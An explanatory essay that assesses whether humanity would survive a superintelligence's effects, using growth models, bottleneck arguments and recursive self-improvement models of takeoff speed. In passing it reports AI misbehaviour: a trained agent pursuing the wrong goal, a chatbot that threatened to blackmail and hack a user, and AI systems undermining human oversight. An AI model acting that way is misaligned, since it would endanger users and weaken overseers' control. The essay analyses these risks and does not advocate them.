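# Would people survive a superintelligence's effects on the world? Judging their size, speed and predictability

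## What the argument says and how to state it so that it can be judged

A superintelligence is an AI system that substantially outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but many leading AI companies have said they aim to do so within the coming decade. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on this work until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

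People give many reasons for this kind of alarm. One of them rests on the sheer scale of what a superintelligence would set in motion, and it runs through four claims:

1. The effects of a superintelligence on the world would be very large.
2. They would come fast, leaving people little time to react.
3. People could not predict them in any detail.
4. So nobody can take it for granted that people would survive them.

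Evidence can bear directly on the size, speed and predictability of a superintelligence's effects. The conclusion about survival is an inference from these, and it needs a separate argument that large effects would be dangerous. The conclusion is modest enough that people who put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 90% could all accept it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that goes much further. Its members think it is impossible to predict precisely what would follow once a superintelligence escaped human control, but they still tend to forecast that human life would not survive it.

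### The terms

Older writing often uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, where newer writing uses superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. A forecast of AGI's effects on the economy is therefore about a system weaker than a superintelligence.

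Both words describe capability, meaning what a system can do when someone uses it, whether or not anyone is yet using it that way. An effect is the difference between the world with the system and a stated comparison world without it, over a stated period. An impressive capability can have little effect. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude model found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts the proof among the year's signs of rapid progress. The capability is startling, but it has not yet changed how anyone grows food or fights a war. A system's effects also depend on the interfaces through which it acts, the permissions it has, how long it acts and who supervises it, which Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask about any system in *How Could AI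 Eliminate Humanity?*

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. This can happen because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their goals line by line, and a system can learn the wrong lesson from its training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues use "misaligned" more loosely, for any propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users or society, which includes the behavior of a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them.

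Unlike most other arguments about AI danger, the argument from large effects does not depend on the AI being misaligned. A system that did exactly what its owners asked could still upset a military balance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that enough disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI gains it.

Extinction means that no living human remains. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this is a demanding standard. A catastrophe that killed billions would not meet it if anyone lived, and human populations are widely dispersed and differ greatly in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. Survival means only avoiding extinction, so a world of scattered survivors with no working states still counts as survival.

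Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people stay alive. It could happen without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people and institutions could hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems seem better at making them. Each transfer may be reasonable, and together they amount to disempowerment only if people permanently lose any realistic means of taking the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of gradual handover "passive" loss of control, as opposed to "active" loss, in which AI systems themselves undermine human oversight.

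Published figures often combine extinction with disempowerment. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%. Those answers can't be used to work out the probability of extinction alone. The term "existential risk" also covers more than extinction. Toby Ord's definition, which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, includes any risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

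There are two practical reasons to distinguish extinction from disempowerment. First, an extinct species controls nothing, so every future with extinction is also one with disempowerment, and adding the two probabilities counts extinction twice. If someone puts extinction at 5% and disempowerment at 12%, the chance of at least one of them is 12%, not 17%. Second, people can agree on how likely disempowerment is and still disagree about how bad it would be. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but he allows that someone optimistic about the future that AI systems would create could question this.

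### Where the argument comes from

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher and a critic of the argument, presented an early version of it in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018). He was speaking at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The premises of what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument are that effects on future generations matter most, that technology will probably make the future very different from the present, and that AI stands out among the technologies likely to bring especially large changes. The conclusion is that working on AI gives a person good leverage over the future.

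The "big deal" argument was about where to direct one's career and donations. Garfinkel found its premises largely convincing but rejected the inference. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well was living through an enormous change, but it is hard to name anything he could have done that would have had a foreseeable benefit lasting to today. For Garfinkel, leverage requires an outcome that could go either way and would then persist. Later in the talk, he separately discussed the fear that an AI accident might derail civilisation, and thought the published case for it was thin.

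The argument got its name a few months later, in January 2019, from *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019). Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had noticed at a conference that people gave very different reasons for thinking AI safety important. He sorted these into six arguments, running roughly from the most specific to the most general, and called the last the "argument from large impacts". He gave it two versions. In the weak version, AGI will change the economy at least as much as industrialisation did, and will therefore alter the long-term future. In the strong version, AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Intelligence gave people their control over the world, so much more intelligent entities will end up controlling the future unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

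The "weak" and "strong" versions of the argument differ in subject as well as strength. The weak version is about an economic jump the size of the industrial revolution, which leaves open who is in charge afterwards, while the strong version, about the second most intelligent species, is entirely about who is in charge. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term consequences of AI, later split off the strong version as a "second species argument", to be assessed separately.

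AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) turned the remainder into five steps. First, advanced AI is likely to have a large impact relative to other developments. Second, it is therefore more likely than they are to affect humanity's long-term trajectory. Third, developments with larger impacts on the future are more worth influencing, other things equal. Fourth, AI might be an exception if it were unusually hard to influence, but it currently looks tractable. Fifth, AI is therefore especially likely to be worth trying to influence. Although the title refers to existential risk ("x-risk"), none of the steps mentions extinction or any other harm.

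In August 2024, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) reduced the argument to two premises: AI development will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. In AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the caption to a picture of replicas of Columbus's ships gives the intuition that events with large consequences for many aspects of life are arguably more likely to have catastrophic ones.

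So the same name covers two arguments, and support for one isn't necessarily support for the other. An AI that was certain to do great good, and that people could steer towards doing even more, would satisfy all five steps of the 2021 version and pose no danger. The 2024 version fails for that AI, because it depends on a general link between size and risk. Garfinkel and Ngo both warned that when a community keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, motivated reasoning may be at work. Here the conclusion changed under the same name, which is easier to miss.

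Neither premise of the 2024 version mentions speed. Grace and Young treat it as a separate argument, "loss of control via speed", which holds that AI will produce very rapid changes, that people need time to make choices that are better than random, and that events could move so fast that human choice no longer matters much. The conclusion is about control, so on its own the argument supports a claim about disempowerment more directly than one about extinction. Ngo raised unpredictability as a concession, arguing that AGI would probably have a very large impact even if people were very uncertain about how it would develop. The four-claim form instead makes that uncertainty one of the reasons for worry.

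Speed is now at the centre of the debate. According to Williams, many people in AI safety in late 2026 expect AI systems to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, which would speed up progress and quickly produce superintelligence. They also expect superintelligence to transform the world very shortly after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. A person could believe all of this and still expect the transformation to go well.

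### What is wrong with "large impact"

AI Impacts published objections alongside the argument, and the most damaging is that "large impact" is too vague to assess. This is partly because it is unclear what counts as one development. On its 2021 page, AI Impacts asks whether modern science is a development, or the survival of global agriculture for another year, and why anyone should pick out "advanced AI" instead of a particular algorithmic tweak. Grouping more things together makes their combined impact bigger, so a development may seem especially big only because of how someone drew its boundary.

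The remaining problem is that the comparison is unclear. An impact is always a difference from some other world, and AI Impacts asks whether that is a world with no AI at all or one that stays much like the present forever. Both are very unlikely. Grace and Young point out that worldwide electricity production has an enormous impact compared with stopping it, yet nobody concludes that power companies are an existential risk. The two also note that minor changes often have large effects on the world, as in the butterfly effect, so by the same reasoning perhaps nobody should ever leave the house.

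These objections are good, but they count more against how people talk about the worry than against the worry itself. Specifying the system, the comparison world, the measure and the period removes most of the vagueness from a claim. Research on narrower AI risks already works this way. In an uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues define it, researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI model against a baseline such as internet access without AI. "Marginal risk" likewise means the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Unlike an uplift study, a civilisation cannot have a control group, so anyone making a claim about superintelligence has to work out the comparison world by reasoning, and still has to state it.

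Take a slogan in wide use, that AI will bring a century of progress in a decade. Rendall and colleagues quote a careful version from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade likely if developers keep scaling AI and nobody collectively agrees to slow down. The bare slogan can be repaired like this:

| Part of the claim | Loose form | Repaired form |
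|---|---|---|
| System | "AI" | All superintelligent systems, every copy, plus whatever people build with their help |
| Comparison world | None | The same world with AI capability held at its December 2026 level, while people go on finding uses for it |
| Measure | "Progress" | Yearly world economic output, after inflation |
| Period | "A decade", from no stated date | The ten years after a superintelligence first goes into use outside the company that built it |
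| Size of the effect | "A century" | Output about 14 times that of the comparison world at the end of the period |

The figure of 14 comes from assuming that the comparison world grows by 3% a year, roughly the recent rate. Over ten years its output rises by a factor of 1.03<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.34. A century of growth at the same rate gives 1.03<sup>100</sup>, or about 19.2, and 19.2 divided by 1.34 is about 14.3. At 2% growth, the same calculation gives about 6. Two people who accept the same slogan could therefore expect levels of output that differ by more than a factor of two.

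Measuring output also reveals a disagreement that the word "progress" hides. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote about technological progress, but the sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite reply that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they are used. Someone might therefore accept that laboratories will make a century's worth of inventions in ten years but reject the claim about output.

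The repair answers each of the objections. Fixing what counts as the system at the start stops anyone from enlarging the effect by redrawing the boundary halfway through an argument. It also allows a fair comparison with the industrial revolution, which was itself a bundle of many technologies. The electricity example no longer works as an objection, because cutting off a technology that people already rely on measures their dependence on it, whereas the question about superintelligence is what its arrival would add. A freeze at present capability gives everyone in the argument the same baseline, though most people don't expect one and it goes further than the Future of Life Institute's statement, which calls for a prohibition only on developing superintelligence. A butterfly's wingbeat may change which storms occur without making the world richer or poorer on average, so measuring an expected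 total instead of mere difference removes most such cases.

When defining survival, the most important thing to specify is the time period. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, avoiding extinction for a stated number of years is different from avoiding it forever, and a probability without a time limit conveys little.

Economic output, however, is a poor measure of danger. It could rise fourteenfold without putting anyone at risk, and an engineered disease could kill everyone before statisticians recorded any growth. A claim about survival should be judged by whether any humans are alive at the end of the period. A claim about disempowerment should be judged by whether people can still change the arrangements under which AI systems operate and, if they cannot, whether they have a realistic way to regain that power.

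### The two replies, and the order of the judgements

Critics of the argument make two main replies. The first is that firms and governments would deploy a superintelligence gradually, over years, so people could notice and correct problems along the way. The second is that human institutions, such as courts, regulators, markets and armed forces, would limit what a superintelligence could do.

The reply about deployment is directed at speed, and it can succeed even if capability itself rises very quickly. The reply about institutions can grant large effects and deny only that they would put survival in doubt. It leans on the reply about deployment all the same, because institutions need time to act. Bengio and colleagues make this connection for the labour market, where they expect gradual improvement and slow adoption to leave workers and policymakers more time to adapt. Williams, who sympathises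 with the sceptics, thinks that their strongest arguments dispute the speed and scale of the change and leave its direction standing. If he is right, much of the dispute is about quantities, and a reader can work through it one quantity at a time. Later judgements depend on earlier ones, so the order matters:

1. Size: how different would the world be from the comparison world?
2. Speed: how quickly could AI capability rise to superintelligence and beyond?
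3. Spread: how soon would new capability pass into actual use by people, firms and governments, a process called diffusion?
4. Predictability: which features of the outcome could people foresee, and which could they not?
5. Survival: would effects of that size, speed and predictability kill everyone, or leave people alive without control?
6. Institutional response: could governments, companies and other bodies limit the effects in time?
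7. Overall probability: what chance of survival do these answers imply, and separately, what chance of disempowerment?

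## Estimating how large the effects could be

A superintelligence would begin as software in data centres, with no farms, factories or laboratories of its own. Estimating its effects therefore requires explaining how better thinking would change the physical world, and then quantifying those changes.

### From better thinking to larger effects

The most obvious way a superintelligence could have large effects is through research. New technology comes from researchers' work, and many copies of a superintelligence could do much of that work. Forethought points out in *The Industrial Explosion* that a company that has trained a powerful system can immediately run millions of copies. Someone who had designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions.

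Better organisation could raise output before any robots arrive, because AI systems could direct human workers. The guesses in Forethought's essay are that this would roughly double what each manual worker produces, that better-run organisations would triple output, and that people moving into manual work would double it. The factors multiply to 12, which the essay rounds to "about 10X". Because the guesses are multiplied, the total is very sensitive to each one. If every factor were 1.5, the total would be about 3.4.

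The largest effects would come from machines that build machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a shortage of workers to run the machines has always kept factories from multiplying explosively. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, they could mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots and build more factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no shortage of energy or materials that would stop this growth early. Humanity produces about 0.01% as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight.

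### Comparison with earlier technologies

One way to estimate the size of a new technology's effects is to measure the effects of a similar older one. The estimate depends largely on which older technology is chosen. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time, and none of them raised the rate for long. Desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen in proportion.

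A technology can have a large effect even when growth stays steady, because its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates what would have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them any new tasks. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, or 57% under the paper's most cautious assumption about how tasks fit together. So "AI will be like electricity" could mean that growth continues at 2% but would have fallen well below that without AI.

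Economic output can also fail to reflect changes that matter a great deal. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. Income growing at 2% a year would have roughly tripled over the same period.

The comparison's main weakness is that people still did most of the thinking with every technology it covers. History is a good guide to machines that take over some tasks, but it has no example of a machine that could take over nearly all cognitive tasks. The comparison is therefore more informative about AI on its way to superintelligence than about superintelligence itself.

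### Growth models

Economists try to get past this by modelling how output depends on what goes into it. A standard production function is

Y = A × K<sup>α</sup> × L<sup>1−α</sup>

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is about one third. Doubling capital alone then raises output by only 26%, since the same number of people have to run twice as many machines. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. But a society can build more machines out of what it saves, and it cannot build more workers that way. Long-run growth in income per person therefore depends on improvements in technology.

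AI that could do everything a worker does would remove this limit. A firm that wanted more labour could buy more chips and robots, so labour would accumulate in the same way as capital. Output would become proportional to the stock of machines:

Y = B × K

where B is the yearly output from each unit of capital. Capital now grows each year by the share of output that people invest, times B, minus the rate at which machines wear out. Jones and Tonetti's starting values are an investment share of 20%, wear of 5% a year, and a capital stock worth two and a half years of output, which makes B equal to 0.4. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, much as before. The difference appears when machines improve. If B doubles, growth rises to 11% a year and stays there. If it doubles again, growth rises to 27%. In the ordinary function, a one-off improvement in technology raises the level of output,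 and the growth rate then drifts back to where it was. Under full automation, each improvement raises the growth rate itself, and steady improvement makes growth accelerate.

Differences in growth rates that look small compound into large differences in output. Output growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in under three. Achieving a century of 3% growth in a decade would require growth of about 34% a year.

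### The bottleneck objection

The equation Y = B × K assumes that machines do every task. Many economists think that the tasks machines can't do would hold back everything else. These bottlenecks, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", set the pace of the whole process because they can't be sped up as much as the other steps. Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

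Their model measures this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and that nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

This table gives the result for three values of σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

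| Tasks that machines do with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work, one third of the economy | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In the middle row, an economy in which all thinking is free, instant and unlimited might be only a fifth richer. (Jones and Tonetti print the gain as 18%, though their formula gives 19%.) But this is a preliminary calculation that leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. The bottom row shows how much the result depends on σ, which economists have not been able to measure under anything like these conditions.

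In the fuller version of the model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more ideas. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, income per person grows by only 2.5% a year in 2075. If all machines improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Jones and Tonetti regard these as extremes and think the truth is probably a mixture. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws the practical lesson in its title from Jones's work, but notes that Jones fully accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing rapidly.

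These forecasts depend on an uncertain measurement of how quickly automation has spread. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one by various dates. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

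Critics mostly accept the equations but dispute the inputs. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) responds to a version of the model in which the fastest case reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by then. The assumption about automation is the right one to question when judging a superintelligence. The slower forecast extrapolates from machines that did only part of the work, whereas a superintelligence would by definition do nearly all of the cognitive work. That would leave physical work and work that people want other people to do.

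Tasks that need people and tasks that need physical work limit different things. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may need people for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, comforting a confused patient with dementia, and playing professional sport. These could hold down the total value of what an economy produces for its people, but they would not stop robots from building power stations. The physical work involved could hold up that construction, at least until robots are good and plentiful. Forethought expects slower progress in physical work than in software. It thinks AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and that robots take perhaps one to four years.

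Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* describes an estimate of how fast an economy could grow once that obstacle was gone. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, so they can be used to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce its own equipment if labour cost nothing. The estimate was a doubling about once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. This assumes the existence of the robots whose absence the weak-links argument relies on. The bottleneck objection is therefore convincing about the period before robots can do most physical work, but much less so afterwards.

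A limit on how much AI can raise output does not limit the harm it can do. In the working-paper version of his article, Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI that was superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system long before the same AI had much effect on growth.

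### A century of research in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a different method. They ask how much research a century of technological progress takes, and whether AI could do that much in ten years. To show the scale, they imagine that everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 had taken only ten years. Pilots would have crossed the Pacific without stopping before the end of 1925, and astronauts would have reached the moon by the middle of 1929.

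The method has to allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, or 50-fold over a century, and all of that growth goes into keeping progress steady as ideas get harder to find. Making a century's progress in a decade would multiply the required effort by about another ten, to 500-fold, before allowing for duplicated work.

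They then compare this requirement with the likely supply. When they wrote, in March 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. In their conservative case, which begins once AI matches the whole human research effort, growth slows to fivefold a year, which is still a ten-million-fold increase over the decade. They multiply the requirement by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, and round the result up to 10,000-fold. The conservative supply is a thousand times larger. Whether AI would reach that starting point and then speed up its own improvement is a question about how fast capability rises.

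Whether a margin of a thousand is enough depends on how laboratories limit research. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that enough extra thinking can always make up for the limit. In a weak-links model, the limit caps the pace of research however much thinking is added. If an indispensable experiment takes a year, a million more researchers won't make it finish sooner. The record of human research also gives some reason for caution. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* recounts that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. The 600-fold estimate already assumes that research becomes less productive, but it extrapolates a pattern from modest increases to an enormous one.

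In reply to the worry about experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments, and could reanalyse old data. They add that simulations could replace some laboratory work. These seem like good reasons to think the upper limit is higher than it looks, though these reasons don't show how much higher.

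They also reply that a century of progress is an average. Enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could make up the total even without advances in medicine or high-energy particle physics. This makes the claim easier to satisfy but less informative. A decade with a century's worth of theorems and no new medicines would count, yet it might change daily life very little. Anyone using the estimate to judge danger needs to know which fields would advance.

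### Does intelligence give power?

All three methods assume that greater intelligence brings greater ability to change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption. They distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people today are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors before technology, because people have accumulated tools and knowledge while their brains have changed little. They see AI as another such tool, which people will have too. They predict that AI alone will not meaningfully outperform people working with AI at forecasting or persuasion. They also think that games like chess give misleading intuitions, because being faster than an opponent seldom matters as much elsewhere.

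The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case about politics in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, and that cleverness has little to do with it. Patel adds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does.

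These arguments are strong against the idea that a single brilliant system would be powerful on its first day, but weaker against the larger claim. People invented their tools by thinking, and a system that did better research, and far more of it, would invent new ones faster. Patel's comparison of people with countries can also support the larger claim, since millions of cooperating copies would resemble a country more than a clever individual. The comparison is weak evidence for either side, though, because rich countries also have better schools and health care, which raise test scores. Authority and trust are harder to get by thinking alone, but firms and governments could grant them to AI systems that performed well.

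Much of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Narayanan and Kapoor call the idea incoherent as people usually conceive of it. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and decline to predict what comes after. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible." Anyone who grants that a superintelligence could exist, even for the sake of argument, is considering a different world from the one Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe. The most important part of their objection is then the claim that human-AI teams will keep up, which becomes doubtful if the humans have little left to contribute.

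### Evidence from mathematics and from the economy

The most dramatic evidence so far comes from mathematics. In mid-2025, AI systems matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

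The work was also cheap. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort cost about $400,000 to $4 million. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements rather than searching for exceptions to them.

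This is strong evidence about what thinking alone can achieve once AI becomes good enough at it. It also shows the effect of running many attempts cheaply. But mathematics has almost no physical weak links, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check many proofs automatically. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected fields like this to speed up most, and drug development much less.

Even in mathematics, a discovery may have few immediate effects. OpenAI's results include a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but the improvement is far too small to be useful in practice. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. He has no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas, and he thinks critics who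 dwell on the lack of applications misunderstand how mathematics eventually advances science and technology. At the time, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, so the lack of human understanding was holding back applications, unless people were willing to leave the applications to AI as well.

Similarly, finding more software flaws has not yet led to a matching rise in their use by attackers. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that databases of known flaws have been growing much faster than databases of flaws that attackers have exploited.

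AI's effects on employment and output have so far been small. In slides from 2025, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate amounts to assuming a 25% gain whenever someone uses AI. The figures are already old for such a fast-moving technology. They are evidence of how much people used the systems of the time, and they put no upper limit on what a superintelligence could do.

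The result from mathematics doesn't apply directly to the physical economy, although people often assume it does. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six on human trials. If AI makes the thinking a thousand times faster, the four years shrink to about a day and a half, but the trials still take six years, so development as a whole is only about 1.7 times faster. AI might also find ways to shorten the trials, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. An estimate for any physical industry should be based on how much faster each step could get.

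Today's modest output figures don't show that the effects will always be modest. Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast has three versions that are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, some tasks always need people and growth dwindles. In the third, human work shrinks towards nothing without ever quite disappearing.

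## Estimating how fast AI capability could rise

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay on how people have since interpreted the idea, opens by quoting the passage.

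Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress speed up. Good assumed that the first would lead to the second, without giving an argument. If each new design took twice as long to find as the one before, an ultraintelligent machine could keep improving itself forever and progress would still slow down. Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder compared with how quickly AI gets better at doing it.

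### One machine or a whole economy

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how fast AI capability could rise. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull away from the rest of the world over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. His main reason was recursion, which he said happens when people give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms" (quoted in Lambert 2026, *Lossy self-improvement*). Human inventors improve their tools but keep the same brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky also pointed to evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could do vastly more.

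Hanson agreed that growth could become much faster. Extrapolating from the jumps in growth that came with farming and then industry, he thought the world economy might one day double every month or so. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, because innovation usually comes as many small improvements in many places. Firms trade and copy these improvements, so no single project stays far ahead for long.

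The debate was therefore more about where growth would happen than how fast. The location affects the danger, because if one project pulls far ahead, everyone else has nothing comparable to respond with. Events since then partly support both sides. Frontier AI has needed huge data centres and a large industry, which fits Hanson's view better than the idea of a lone machine, though Lambert sees the best models consolidating in the hands of two or perhaps three companies. But those companies now use their strongest models in-house before anyone else can, so the gains from AI research go first to the company that made them.

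Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a continuous rise in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that because many people are trying to build useful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse but already very useful system before anyone builds one that can transform the world. Christiano answered the example from evolution by noting that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could jump suddenly once evolution began to favor it. AI developers, by contrast, have been aiming at usefulness all along.

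Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Growth can be continuous and still extremely steep, though people often take "continuous" to mean "gradual". Christiano's argument makes it likely that people will have weaker systems to learn from, but it doesn't establish how many months they would have to do so.

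### A model of the feedback

A simple model shows what the speed depends on. In the model, each doubling of cumulative research yields r doublings of software capability. Cumulative research is all the AI research done so far, and software capability is how much useful thinking AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power.

One doubling of capability then requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>. The amount of new research needed grows by that same factor from one doubling to the next. If AI does all the research, however, each doubling of capability also means that the research gets done twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes

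2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go like this:

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 6 months | 96 months |
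| All five | 17 months | 30 months | 186 months |

In every column, AI improves itself and capability ends up 32 times higher, but progress speeds up only where r is above 1. Where r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and where r is below 1, it slows down.

At r = 2 the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 20 months. No real process can do that, so the model has to fail at some point, presumably as software approaches the best that any program could do on the same chips. The model doesn't include an estimate of that limit, so a value of r above 1 tells us that an explosion would begin, but not how far it would go.

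In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that r is about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling again takes six months, five doublings take about 14 months at r = 3.6, about two years at r = 1.2, and 49 years at r = 0.4. The central estimate is above the threshold, but the range is wide enough to be consistent with almost any view about speed.

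The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away". If his measure corresponds to r, where the loop sustains itself at 1, his estimate puts r at about 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, if the first doubling took six months, the next would take eight years.

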